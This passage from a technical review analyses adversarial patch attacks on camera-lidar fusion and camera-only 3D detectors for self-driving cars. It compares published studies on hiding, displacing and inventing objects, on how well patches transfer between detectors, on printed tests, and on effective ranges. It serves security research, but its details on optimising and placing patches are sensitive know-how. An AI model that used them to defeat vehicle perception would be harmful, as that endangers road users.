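mAP stayed higher under the position attack in every case, and was about twice as high or more in three of the four. Under this attack, DETR3D and BEVFormer found more objects but drew worse boxes around them, as one would expect if the attack succeeded. BEVDepth does not show this pattern, and it detected so few objects that the rule for classes with low recall may dominate $Q$. These tests used a small subset of nuScenes, so the values of $Q$ can be used to compare the two attacks with each other but not with Zhu and colleagues' results.

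A separate test with faint one-step noise measured the individual errors. For DETR3D, the mean position error was 0.88 metres under the position attack and 0.91 under the class attack, so aiming at position did not move the matched boxes any farther. The velocity error was higher under the position attack, at 1.19 metres per second compared with 0.91 under the class attack. NDS caps this error at 1, so it reflects only part of the increase. A wrong velocity could still matter to a vehicle predicting whether a car will cut in.

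The detectors differed more in their resistance to position attacks than to class attacks. Xie and colleagues measured an NDS of 0.169 for BEVDepth under pixel noise aimed at position, and 0.111 for PGD-Det, which has the same kind of backbone but no BEV grid.

Lidar should make displacement harder in a fusion detector. A camera-only detector infers distance from the image, so a pattern that changes the inferred distance can move the box along the line of sight. In a fusion detector, the lidar points still mark where the car's surface is. TransFusion also predicts an initial box from lidar features before refining it with the image. The small changes in $Q$ fit this explanation, but Zhu and colleagues' attack could succeed without moving any boxes.

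The image can still influence box geometry in a fusion detector, as the shrunken boxes in *BadFusion* show. But that was a backdoor attack, so we can't infer from it whether a patch could do the same to a normally trained network.

### Invented objects

Road posters can make camera-only detectors report vehicles that do not exist. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, present AdvRoad, a method that generates posters resembling ordinary road surface. Like Zhu and colleagues, they used the detector's training loss, but they replaced the true labels with a false vehicle at the poster's position and then lowered the loss instead of raising it. The search therefore favoured patterns that led the detector to predict a vehicle there.

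Posters measuring 2 by 4 metres were inserted into nuScenes images, 7 to 10 metres from the vehicle, in 2,000 attempts against each of six camera-only detectors. An attempt succeeded if the detector placed a box within a given distance of the poster's centre. With a limit of 2 metres, the success rate ranged from 37% for one version of BEVFormer to 63% for one version of BEVDet. With a limit of half a metre, it ranged from 8% to 29%.

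The attack's success depended on the poster's pattern. At most 1.5% of attempts counted as successes without a poster, and at most 8% did with a random poster. A flat photograph of a real vehicle succeeded in 6% to 45% of attempts. Posters that did not have to resemble a road succeeded in 83% to 93%, so requiring that resemblance considerably weakened the attack. Wang and colleagues counted boxes with scores as low as 0.1, and a vehicle using Cheng and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 would discard some of them.

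A printed AdvRoad poster also worked against a detector trained for the test vehicle's own camera. Success rates ranged from 19.5% indoors to 49.4% in sunlight. The vehicle's lidar was used only to label the training data, and the attacked detector never received its points.

Cheng and colleagues' road patch reduced BEVFormer's mAP by only about 1%, but BEVFormer reported a false vehicle at 37% to 45% of the AdvRoad posters. The two tests used different versions of BEVFormer and different scenes, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a detector that finds the real objects around a road patch may also report a false one on top of it, so the road-patch results don't show whether the fusion detectors that withstood the patch would avoid reporting false objects.

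### Would intact lidar prevent this?

Neither Cheng and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, nor Cui and colleagues optimised a camera-only patch to make a fusion detector move an object's box or create a false one. AdvRoad and the attacks by Xie and colleagues targeted only camera-only detectors.

The closest evidence on whether a patch can create a false object is Park and colleagues' attack on AVOD, which changed only the camera image and usually made the detector report a vehicle that wasn't there. A patch would probably be less effective than their changes to the whole image, but AVOD still reported vehicles that were absent from the lidar data.

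Tu and colleagues, whose rooftop object also changed the lidar data, included invented objects in their objective. They lowered

$$L_{\mathrm{false}} = \sum_{b} \ln(1 - s_b)$$

where the sum covers candidate boxes $b$ that overlap no real object, and $s_b$ is a candidate's score. This term falls as the scores approach 1. On XENITH, the object designed through the image branch produced at least one false box in 10.8% of cases, compared with 4.2% for random objects. On KITTI, false boxes appeared in 3.4% of cases, compared with 2.0% for random objects.

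Correct lidar points can even contribute to errors, such as the false boxes far behind the car. Tu and colleagues note that a mismatch of a few pixels between the image and the lidar points is enough to cause these boxes. Such mismatches arise because an image feature also contains information from neighbouring pixels, and because the lidar scans continuously while the camera records a single moment.

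In TransFusion, a false object would have to pass both the heatmap and the final classification. Suppose the lidar-only heatmap is 0 on an empty stretch of road and a poster raises the fused heatmap to 0.8. Their average is 0.4, which could be enough to select a candidate. If the image features then produce a class probability of 0.9, the final score is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.6$, twice the threshold. If the poster raises the fused heatmap only to 0.1, the same class probability gives a score of about 0.21, which falls below the threshold. BEVFusion-MIT has no separate lidar heatmap to lower the average, so a poster may create false objects more easily there.

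Distance probably matters as well. Missing lidar points are strong evidence against a false car 8 metres away, but weaker evidence at 50 metres, where even a real car returns few points. However, a poster on the road covers very few pixels at that distance.

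## Whether a patch works on other scenes and other detectors

In nearly all the attacks described so far, researchers optimised a pattern for one detector and tested it on the same detector, often with the same object or in the same street. An attacker outside the laboratory might need a patch that transfers, meaning that it still works under conditions different from those in which the attacker made it. A patch can transfer to later frames of the same clip, to other objects, to other places or to other detectors, and success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a pattern that hides every van in a city from one detector might fail against a car that uses a different one.

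### New frames, new objects and new places

Cheng and colleagues call their road patch universal because it can affect objects that were absent from the frames they used to make it. The test covered only new frames and new passers-by in one place, since both halves of the clip show the same junction from the same stationary car. The results also don't separate newcomers from objects that appear in both halves. The patch did affect more than objects that stayed in the same spot, since AP in BEVFusion-PKU fell by 76% for pedestrians and by 32% for barriers, which don't move. However, people waiting to cross may well appear in both halves too.

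A test in the driving simulator CARLA is clearer on this point. Cheng and colleagues made a road patch for BEVFusion-PKU from recordings of a simulated junction, then tested it there with different pedestrians. AP for pedestrians fell from 0.457 to 0.184, about 60%, which is good evidence that a patch can work with different pedestrians in the same place. Even without a patch, the detector was much weaker in CARLA than in the nuScenes clip, because the team did not retrain it for simulated images.

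The main nuScenes test of object patches covered only new frames of one vehicle in one drive. Cheng and colleagues tested patches in a different scene only in the simulator, using patches made against DeepInteraction in another simulated scene. A 1-by-1-metre patch lowered the target's score from 0.711 to 0.074 at 5 metres, and from 0.655 to 0.146 at 15 metres. A 0.5-by-0.5-metre patch lowered the score to 0.146 at 5 metres but only to 0.626 at 15 metres. The two scenes share the simulator's rendering, so they probably differ less than two real streets do.

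The traffic-cone experiment by Cui and colleagues gives better evidence on whether a patch works in new places, because the cone's colouring was not optimised on any of the 86 test scenes. The colouring worked reliably on DeepInteraction but usually failed on BEVFusion-MIT. The experiment used the same cone throughout, so it does not show whether a colouring works on other objects.

The table shows what was new in each test with a fusion detector and intact lidar.

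| Test | New frames | New objects | New places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, road patch, nuScenes | Yes | Some passers-by | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, road patch, simulator | Yes | Yes, pedestrians | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, object patch, nuScenes | Yes | No | Later part of the same drive |
| Cheng and colleagues, object patch, simulator | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Cui and colleagues, recoloured cone | Yes | No | Yes |
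| Zhu and colleagues, same patch all scene | No | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, one pattern per class | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

There is no column for new detectors because every test in the table used the detector for which the researchers had optimised the pattern.

### What an attacker loses with a general pattern

With one pattern for all cars, an attacker would not have to record each target. Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing such a pattern on fusion detectors when they used a single pattern for each object class. They do not mention holding out any objects for testing, so their results show how well one pattern works on many objects but may overstate how well it would work on new ones.

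The loss from using a general pattern can be estimated by comparing it with patches made separately for each object, frame and camera view. If $A_0$ is the clean mAP, $A_{\text{class}}$ the mAP with one pattern per class and $A_{\text{object}}$ the mAP with separate patches, the share of the damage that survives is

$$R = \frac{A_0 - A_{\text{class}}}{A_0 - A_{\text{object}}}$$

For TransFusion with 10% patches, $R = (67.2 - 65.0)/(67.2 - 46.5)$, or 11%. The table gives mAP in percent and the resulting shares for two patch sizes.

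| Detector | 1% patch: separate | One per class | $R$ | 10% patch: separate | One per class | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 62.5 | 66.6 | 13% | 46.5 | 65.0 | 11% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 57.0 | 67.2 | 11% | 29.1 | 61.4 | 18% |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 12.7 | 33.2 | 16% | 2.1 | 8.1 | 83% |
| BEVDet (camera only) | 10.1 | 16.1 | 69% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 97% |

The camera-only detectors differ too much from each other for lidar to be the obvious reason that general patterns are less effective against the fusion detectors. With 1% patches, BEVFormer's share drops to 16%, close to the shares for the fusion detectors, while BEVDet's is still 69%. The 10% patches suggest a larger effect of lidar, but separate patches of that size left BEVFormer with almost no accuracy, so even a somewhat weaker attack would do about as much damage. The two attacks also used different optimisation settings,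 which may account for part of the gap.

At all four patch sizes that Zhu and colleagues tested against fusion detectors, using one pattern for a whole class reduced the damage by more than 80% compared with patches made for individual objects. How well a patch works on the car it was made for may therefore be a poor guide to how well a mass-produced sticker could work.

Xie and colleagues optimised a general patch against PGD-Det, a camera-only detector, on nuScenes and applied it to KITTI images, which were taken in other places with a different camera. On objects in the easiest of KITTI's three difficulty levels, the detector's accuracy fell from 64.4 without a patch to 53.6 with a random pattern and 44.2 with the optimised one. The optimised pattern transferred, but more than half of the total loss came from covering part of the object.

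### The attacker who knows everything

Cheng and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the network and which object or junction to attack. The attacker records the target beforehand by following the object or stopping at the junction. To project the patch correctly, the attacker also needs the height and optical properties of the victim's camera, and then only has to print the patch and put it in place.

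Cheng and colleagues suggest three ways an attacker could learn the detector's weights: reverse-engineering the victim's vehicle, using an open-source system, or getting them from an insider. They point out that other research on attacking self-driving systems also assumes the attacker knows the weights. This assumption is also sensible for measuring the worst case, since an attack that fails with full knowledge of the network is unlikely to succeed with less.

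The assumption is easier to criticise as a description of a real threat. An attacker cannot currently get the kind of detector they attacked from open-source driving systems because, as they acknowledge, the public systems Apollo and Autoware fuse the results of separate detectors. An attacker can download the weights of a research detector such as BEVFusion-MIT, but a car manufacturer would have trained its own network on its own data. Even with the same architecture, its weights would be different, and they might change with each software update. The attacker would then need either a new leak or a patch that transfers.

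Cheng and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could respond by guarding their models better. But keeping the weights secret gives little protection if a patch made on a public network also works on a private one.

### From one detector to another

Cheng and colleagues successfully attacked six fusion detectors, each with its own patch. They do not report testing one detector's patch on another. Their results show that each detector has a weakness, but not whether it is the same one.

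Zhu and colleagues tested transfer between 3D detectors, but with faint noise over the whole image instead of patches. They computed the noise on one detector, applied it to others, and found that it transferred better between detectors with similar architectures. BEV features made no significant difference. Their discussion gives no separate result for fusion detectors, so it does not show how much intact lidar reduces transfer.

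Xie and colleagues report the most detailed results for patches, from tests on seven camera-only 3D detectors. They optimised one patch for each detector on a small nuScenes training set, then tested every patch on all seven detectors with unseen images. The patches were meant to make the detector label cars as pedestrians and everything else as cars. As a control, they used a random pattern of the same size, to separate the effect of the optimised colours from that of covering part of the object.

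The table shows how much more the optimised patch lowered mAP than the random pattern did, in percent, calculated from their scores. PETR is another transformer-based detector. Bold cells mark results where the patch was tested on the detector it was made on.

| Patch made on | BEVFormer | DETR3D | PETR | FCOS3D | PGD-Det | BEVDet | BEVDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 22 | 25 | 73 | **70** | 65 | 47 | 41 |
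| PGD-Det | 16 | 18 | 28 | 55 | **65** | 38 | 53 |
| PETR | 9 | 13 | **51** | 23 | 25 | 35 | 20 |
| DETR3D | 2 | **7** | 13 | 19 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| BEVFormer | **5** | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| BEVDepth | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | **7** |
| BEVDet | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | **9** | 4 |

A patch's effect depended heavily on the detector it was made on. The patch made on FCOS3D lowered every detector's mAP by at least 22%, while the one made on BEVDet lowered it by at most 9%, even against BEVDet itself. The two patches that transferred best were made on FCOS3D and PGD-Det, which process each camera image separately.

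The FCOS3D patch did more damage to five of the seven detectors than the patches optimised on those detectors themselves. BEVDet lost 47% to the FCOS3D patch and 9% to its own. A white-box attack should be at least as strong as a transferred one, since the attacker could always have chosen the transferred pattern. The optimisation on BEVDet evidently failed to find a pattern that strong, perhaps because BEVDet's gradients are less useful for deciding which colours to change. An attacker might therefore do better to make the patch on a network that is easier to optimise against, and a detector that resists a general patch optimised on it may still be vulnerable to one optimised on another detector.

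*The Meeseeks Mesh* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) is sometimes cited for a more general attack. It placed simulated 3D objects near vehicles and reported that these objects could suppress the detection of those vehicles at various positions and distances. A later version, *SABER*, was published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. The method optimises the shape and appearance of an object that stands beside a vehicle without touching it. It renders the object into all the camera views with correct perspective and removes any part that would be hidden behind something else.

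*SABER* reports that these objects consistently made several BEV detectors less accurate. This is mainly evidence of transfer to other vehicles, positions and viewpoints. It would be evidence of transfer between detectors only if an object fooled a detector that wasn't used to optimise it. All the detectors *SABER* targets use only cameras. A fusion vehicle's lidar would also detect a solid object at the roadside, so the attack would no longer be camera-only.

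### Patches made on several detectors

An attacker who doesn't know the target can optimise one patch against several known detectors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, did this with 2D detectors, which draw boxes in a single image and receive no lidar data. Their method, AdvAD, looks for the pattern

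$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_p \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m L_m(p)$$

where $L_m$ is low when the patch succeeds against detector $m$, and $\alpha_m$ is that detector's weight in the sum. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network lowers only one term, so the search favours patterns that exploit something the networks share.

The patches were made on pairs drawn from three common detectors, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD. Each pair leaves one detector out, which gives three tests of transfer. The table shows mAP in percent on MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

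| Detector left out | mAP, random noise patch | mAP, patch made on the other two | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 60.1 | 28.2 | 53% |
| SSD | 56.2 | 32.1 | 43% |
| Faster R-CNN | 52.5 | 33.9 | 36% |

These are large effects on detectors that the optimisation never used, and the patches also came from a different image dataset. Adding a second detector improved the transfer, but an older method that used only YOLOv5 already achieved most of it, lowering SSD's result to 37.5. Adjusting the weights $\alpha_m$ during the optimisation, which Zhu, Zhou and colleagues present as a main contribution, changed SSD's result by only 0.1 points.

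The study is about driving, but its measured results come from general photographs, and its simulated and printed driving scenes are only visual examples. It shows that 2D detectors can share weaknesses. The image backbone of a 3D fusion detector could have the same weaknesses, but the detector could still find the object with lidar.

### Why fusion could make transfer harder or easier

In the toy model of fusion, a patch changes a fused feature by $w\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change the patch causes in an image feature and $w$ is the weight the network gives that feature. Both can differ between detectors. In the earlier invented example, $w = 0.2$ and $\Delta = -10$ lowered the detection score from 0.88 to 0.12. Suppose a second detector has the same clean score but a different image backbone. If this backbone reacts less to the pattern, so that $\Delta$ is only $-4$, the score falls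 to 0.60. If it reacts just as strongly but the network gives the image half the weight, the score falls to 0.50. With both differences, the score falls only to 0.77. All three scores are well above the threshold of 0.3, so the object is still detected.

A patch optimised against a fusion detector is also tailored to how that detector uses lidar, and another network may combine the same lidar data differently. Differences in image size could make the patch less effective too, because each detector resizes the camera images in its own way. However, the FCOS3D patch in Xie and colleagues' tests still worked on BEVDet, which uses much smaller images.

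Shared backbones could make transfer easier. Developers often start from publicly available weights, and TransFusion and DeepInteraction both froze the image backbone while training the rest of the detector. If two detectors contain the same frozen backbone, a patch changes their image features in the same way, and only the later layers differ. An attacker who guessed the backbone correctly could then optimise a patch to distort its features without knowing anything else about the detector. But sharing an architecture without the same weights may not help much. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the FCOS3D patch did more damage to PETR than to BEVDepth, even though BEVDepth uses the same version of ResNet as FCOS3D and PETR uses a different one.

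A detector's fusion design probably limits the transfer of road patches more than its backbone weights do. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and PointAugmenting withstood road patches optimised for them, so there is little reason to expect a patch made on BEVFusion-PKU to work better against them. Transfer between the two BEVFusion detectors is more plausible.

### A test that would settle it

Much of the work for a first test with object patches is already done. Cheng and colleagues made a patch of the same size for the same vehicle on each of seven detectors. Applying each fusion detector's patch to the other five, with the true lidar data, would give 30 results without any new optimisation. For a patch made on detector $s$ and tested on detector $t$, a useful measure is

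$$T_{s \to t} = \frac{S_t^{\text{random}} - S_t^{(s)}}{S_t^{\text{random}} - S_t^{(t)}}$$

Here $S_t^{\text{random}}$ is the vehicle's score on detector $t$ with a random print, $S_t^{(s)}$ is its score with the transferred patch, and $S_t^{(t)}$ is its score with the patch made for $t$. A value of 0 means the transferred patch works no better than a random print, and 1 means it works as well as the detector's own patch. The results for FCOS3D suggest that values above 1 are possible.

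The BEVFormer patch would be especially informative because an attacker can make it without lidar data. If it hid the vehicle from the fusion detectors, an attacker might need only ordinary camera footage of the target. The test should also include a second version of each fusion detector, with the same architecture but trained from a different random initialization. If patches worked on these versions but not on other designs, an attacker would need to know the architecture but not the weights. If they failed even on the retrained versions, retraining a detector could be enough to make an existing patch useless.

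One vehicle would again be too few, so a full study would repeat this with many vehicles and count how often each falls below the detection threshold. It could also follow AdvAD by using five fusion detectors to make a patch and testing it on the sixth, which is closer to what an attacker without inside knowledge would do.

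## From simulated patches to printed ones

Most of the results so far come from patterns digitally inserted into recorded images. A printed pattern also has to work despite the printer's limited range of colours, changing daylight, a different camera and a moving vehicle. Cheng and colleagues tested their road patch first in a driving simulator and then as a printed patch. It worked in both tests, but neither had a vehicle drive past a printed patch with its camera and lidar running.

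### Four times of day in a simulator

In the CARLA simulator, the patch was part of the simulated street, so the vehicle recorded it like any other road marking. Cheng and colleagues matched the simulated sensors to those of the nuScenes vehicles and placed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the road, 7 metres ahead of the vehicle. They repeated the test on BEVFusion-PKU at four times of day, which changed the direction and strength of the light.

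| Time of day | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy, with patch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 0.428 | 0.191 | 55% |
| 12:00 | 0.457 | 0.184 | 60% |
| 15:00 | 0.481 | 0.165 | 66% |
| 18:00 | 0.430 | 0.204 | 53% |

The paper labels these figures mAP, but its text describes the noon result as average precision for pedestrians, so the whole table probably covers only pedestrians.

Lighting made little difference to the attack, but it is unclear whether the same patch was used at all four times of day or each time had its own. If each had its own, the results would show that an attacker can adapt a patch to the light, but not that a single print works all day. A real print can also crease, get dirty or reflect glare, and the paper doesn't mention simulating any of these effects.

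### Three people and a printed patch

Cheng and colleagues made a road patch against BEVFusion-PKU and printed it at 2 by 2.5 metres. On a closed road, they put an iPhone 13 on a tripod at the height of the nuScenes front camera, with a similar field of view. Three volunteers stood where pedestrians appear in a nuScenes recording, and the researchers photographed them with and without the patch on the road. They then replaced the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs, leaving the other five camera views and the lidar points unchanged.

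| Pedestrian | Score, original image | Score, new photo without patch | Score, new photo with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.693 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.237 |
| Mean | 0.673 | 0.672 | 0.217 |

In photographs that seem to have been taken at 6 p.m., the patch lowered the mean score by 68%, and all three pedestrians' scores ended below the detection threshold of 0.3. At 9 a.m., it lowered the mean score by 62%, from 0.663 to 0.253. The pattern therefore still worked after being printed and photographed again, in two kinds of daylight.

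The test provides less evidence about fusion than about printing, because no frame contains camera and lidar data from the same scene. The lidar points come from the people in the original recording, while the photographs show the volunteers. Without the patch, the scores for the original and the new images are almost equal, which suggests that combining the two sources did not impair detection. But the lidar never scanned the print, so the test can't show whether a large sheet of paper on the asphalt changes the lidar data enough to matter. There may also be small mismatches between the volunteers' positions and the lidar points, and nobody knows whether these would make the patch more or less effective.

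The setup was also easy because the camera, the patch and the people all stayed still. There was no motion blur or vibration, and the patch kept the same place and size in the image. The test had no control with a random print of the same size, but the patch lay beside the volunteers, so it can't have worked by hiding part of their bodies.

The phone itself is a smaller concern. Cheng and colleagues point out that self-driving vehicles usually don't have high-end cameras, citing a price of about $65 for a Tesla camera. But cameras also differ in how they process colour and contrast. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), a study of printed patches seen from the air, cites earlier work showing that these differences can strongly affect an attack.

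The choice of detector and patch limits the result more than the choice of camera does. Even in recorded images, a road patch defeats only two fusion detectors, and BEVFusion-PKU is one of them. The object patch, which worked on all six fusion detectors, was never printed.

### How close the vehicle has to be

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of distance only with simulated patches. Their 3-by-5-metre road patch abruptly lost its effect on BEVFusion-PKU beyond 9 metres, and the small change in its apparent size doesn't seem enough to explain this. The results for the full set of distances allow a closer check of that explanation.

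With $f$ again for the camera's focal length and $g$ for its height, a patch on flat road whose near edge is at distance $z_n$ and whose far edge is at $z_f$ has an apparent height of

$$h = fg\left(\frac{1}{z_n} - \frac{1}{z_f}\right)$$

and, if its width is $W$, it covers an area of

$$A = \frac{f^2 g W}{2}\left(\frac{1}{z_n^2} - \frac{1}{z_f^2}\right)$$

The published distances refer to the centre of the patch. If the 5-metre side lies along the road, a patch at 9 metres runs from 6.5 to 11.5 metres, and the bracket in the first formula is 0.0669. At 9.5 metres the bracket is 0.0595, so the patch looks only 11% shorter and its area in the image shrinks by about a sixth.

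The table uses the approximate values for the nuScenes front camera given earlier, $f = 1{,}140$ pixels and $g = 1.5$ metres. The first row is the smaller patch from the main road-patch experiment, which used the same scene and detector.

| Patch | Distance | Apparent height (pixels) | Share of front image | Fall in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2.5 m | 7 m | 90 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 3 × 5 m | 7 m | 200 | 7.8% | 65% |
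| 3 × 5 m | 8 m | 148 | 4.9% | 70% |
| 3 × 5 m | 9 m | 114 | 3.3% | 59% |
| 3 × 5 m | 9.5 m | 102 | 2.7% | 9% |
| 3 × 5 m | 10 m | 91 | 2.3% | 0.3% |

Between 7 and 9 metres, the large patch's area in the image shrank by more than half, but its effect barely weakened. At 10 metres it had no effect, even though it covered slightly more of the image than the small patch did at 7 metres, where mAP fell by 57%. The number of pixels therefore can't fully explain why the large patch stopped working so suddenly between 9 and 10 metres.

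Part of the drop comes from how mAP averages over the scene's objects. Bicycles lost all of their average precision with the patch at 9 metres and none at 9.5, which suggests there were very few of them. The published falls in mAP are close to a plain average over four groups of objects (motor vehicles, barriers, pedestrians and bicycles), so bicycles account for about half of the drop. Motor vehicles had already recovered by 8.5 metres, where their average precision fell by only 3%, compared with 84% at 8 metres.

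The optimisation may explain the rest. When Cheng and colleagues rotated the patch at 8 metres, three of the seven angles gave nearly identical falls, about 45% for motor vehicles and 25% to 28% for bicycles. At three other angles, the falls were under 7% for motor vehicles and 100% for bicycles. The angles in each group are not adjacent, so the viewing angle itself is unlikely to be the cause. If every angle had its own patch, the optimisation may have converged on one of two kinds of pattern, and at 9.5 metres it may have failed to find a good one. Rerunning the optimisation several times at that distance would show whether 9 metres is a real limit. Until then, it would be unwise to treat a road patch 10 metres away as harmless.

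Object patches gave much more regular results when Cheng and colleagues tested three sizes against DeepInteraction at five distances in the simulator. The table lists eight of the fifteen combinations, ordered by the number of pixels the patch would cover if it faced the same camera directly.

| Patch | Distance | Pixels covered (estimate) | Score, no patch | Score, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
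| 0.5 × 0.5 m | 15 m | 1,400 | 0.655 | 0.626 |
| 1 × 0.5 m | 15 m | 2,900 | 0.655 | 0.480 |
| 0.5 × 0.5 m | 10 m | 3,200 | 0.643 | 0.402 |
| 0.5 × 0.5 m | 8 m | 5,100 | 0.682 | 0.191 |
| 1 × 1 m | 15 m | 5,800 | 0.655 | 0.146 |
| 1 × 0.5 m | 10 m | 6,500 | 0.643 | 0.242 |
| 1 × 1 m | 10 m | 13,000 | 0.643 | 0.127 |
| 1 × 1 m | 5 m | 52,000 | 0.711 | 0.074 |

In all fifteen combinations, patches that covered at least 5,100 pixels pushed the score below 0.3, and patches that covered 3,200 or fewer did not. A 1-metre square would cover 5,100 pixels at about 16 metres and 3,200 at about 20. If the same limits hold for that square, its maximum range against this detector is between about 16 and 20 metres. A printed patch may well have a shorter range, because printing and the camera both lose fine detail.

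### Printed patches on camera-only detectors

Two recent studies cover some of what the printed test left out. One used a moving car, and the other compared patches on an object with patches around it. Both tested camera-only 2D detectors, so they don't show what lidar would add.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, filmed from inside a car that drove towards a standing person at about 7 km/h, starting 20 metres away. The person wore an A4 printout of the patch on their chest. With a blank sheet instead, the detector YOLOv4-tiny found the person reliably, with a confidence above 0.9. With the patch, it missed the person in 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, from just under 4 metres away until the car reached them. With three patches from older studies, it missed the person for between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds in the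 same setup.

So a small printed patch can keep working while the camera moves, at least at walking pace and very close up. The long gap in detection began only at distances below 4 metres, and the detector had presumably found the person at least some of the time before that. Cao and colleagues warn that recordings with different patches can never match exactly in lighting, background and position, and they give durations for only one detector.

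They also argue that mAP exaggerates how well patches work. If a patch breaks one good box around a pedestrian into several poor ones, mAP falls sharply, but a vehicle would still brake for something at that spot. They propose a stricter measure that counts an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person in it has no box touching them. For example, they tested a patch made on YOLOv2 with an earlier method, T-SEA, against Faster R-CNN. Compared with random patches, it lowered mAP from 82.5 to 53.4, but the share of images with a completely missed person rose only from 23% to 26%.

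The same problem could affect the mAP results for fusion detectors. It affects the printed test less, because Cheng and colleagues reported scores for individual pedestrians in that test. Whether a vehicle would brake for a poor bounding box depends on its planning software, which Cao and colleagues did not test.

Woo and Lee compared simulated and printed patches meant to hide cars from an aerial camera, using the detector YOLOv3. One patch covered most of the car's roof, and another consisted of three strips on the ground around the car. In digital images, the strips lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present by 86% on average, compared with 73% for the roof patch.

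In print the order reversed. On a side street filmed from about 40 metres up, the roof patch lowered mean confidence by 66% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. The strips lowered it by 57% in one test and 25% in the other. The roof patch was less reliable in a car park filmed from a drone at 60 metres, where the fall ranged from 25% to 79%. (The table of physical results carries a citation to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so these may be older measurements.)

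Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb, whereas a roof patch moves with its target. If the same is true on the road, a background patch should lose more effectiveness than an object patch when printed. The printed road patch did not obviously do so, but it was tested with a fixed camera and fixed positions, which left little room for such disturbances. The object patch may be the more serious physical threat to fusion detectors, but it has not been tested in printed form.

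The aerial study also shows why a random print is a useful control. In the digital images, random patterns in the same places lowered confidence by 29% on the roof and 21% around the car. Some of a print's effect may come from its being large and unusual, even when it covers none of the target.

### When missed frames become driving errors

A vehicle may still stop even if its detector misses a pedestrian. After detection, a tracker links boxes from successive frames into objects with a history, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planner decides when to brake. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used 121 published papers to trace how errors pass through these stages. They stress that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm at the level of the whole vehicle.

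They say a camera patch that hides an object can lead to a collision only if the misses continue from frame to frame, the hidden object is close, and the vehicle is moving. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets only their middle grade for continuity, which is too low to meet the first condition. They also require that the vehicle perceive objects with cameras alone, which is too narrow a condition for the detectors discussed here. When a patch lowers the score that BEVFusion-PKU computes from both sensors, the object is missing from the fused result, and the vehicle needs another source of information to recover it.

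A tracker is one such source, because it can remember an object for a while after the detector loses it. Suppose it drops an object after ten missed frames in a row. If the patch hides the object in each frame independently with probability $q$, the chance that any given ten frames are all misses is $q^{10}$. That is 3% for $q = 0.7$, 35% for $q = 0.9$ and 90% for $q = 0.99$. In reality misses tend to come in runs because successive frames look alike, which helps the attacker. A mean score of 0.2 therefore isn't enough to judge the danger, which depends on the longest run of misses. Cao and colleagues reported that figure, but Cheng and colleagues did not.

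Memory helps only with objects the vehicle has already detected. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van while the patch is in view may never enter the tracker's list. A vehicle waiting at a junction beside a road patch is therefore more vulnerable than one approaching from far away.

The distances matter in the same way. A vehicle at speed $v$ that reacts after a time $t$ and brakes with deceleration $a$ needs a stopping distance of

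$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A vehicle with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared needs 1.3 metres to stop from 7 km/h, 10 metres from 30 km/h and 23 metres from 50 km/h. In the test by Cao and colleagues, a vehicle that retained its detection of the person from 5 metres away could have stopped in time, even though the detector then missed the person for over two seconds.

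The same reasoning applies to a road patch that works only up to about 9 metres. A vehicle approaching at 30 km/h has to start braking before it gets that close, while its detector still works normally. An object patch with a range of 16 to 20 metres is less reassuring at that speed. The vehicle takes about one second to travel from 18 metres away to 10, the last point at which it can stop behind a stationary car, and the tracker would have to keep the car's track for that second. At 50 km/h, braking has to begin before the patch takes effect.

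These estimates support Cheng and colleagues' view that the danger is greatest in slow traffic and when a vehicle starts moving again behind another. Distance gives little protection in these situations because the patch is already in range. A vehicle that keeps a stationary car in memory for only a second or two could lose track of it at a traffic light and then drive into it.

None of this has been fully tested with a fusion detector. Cheng and colleagues did not attack a complete driving system on the road, citing cost and safety. They did not do so in simulation either, because they said no public driving system contains such a detector. This gap is common in the field. Most of the 48 studies Khan and colleagues reviewed tested attacks only on datasets or in simulators. They recommend using test tracks, or setups that connect real vehicle hardware to a simulation.

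### The fusion that vehicles actually use

Whether the results apply to real vehicles also depends on how those vehicles combine their sensors. Cheng and colleagues describe the public systems Apollo and Autoware as using decision-level fusion, in which a camera-only patch does not change the lidar's list of objects. They attribute the success of earlier lidar-only attacks on Apollo to the greater weight it gave to lidar results. If they are right, a camera-only patch would probably have had little effect on Apollo's final list of objects.

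That description is more than two years old, and for Autoware the paper refers to Autoware.ai, an early version of the project. Software of this kind changes quickly, and Cheng and colleagues observed that industry was adopting feature-level fusion. The description therefore doesn't establish whether current releases are safe or vulnerable. That depends on which detectors a release runs and what its later stages do when the camera and lidar disagree.

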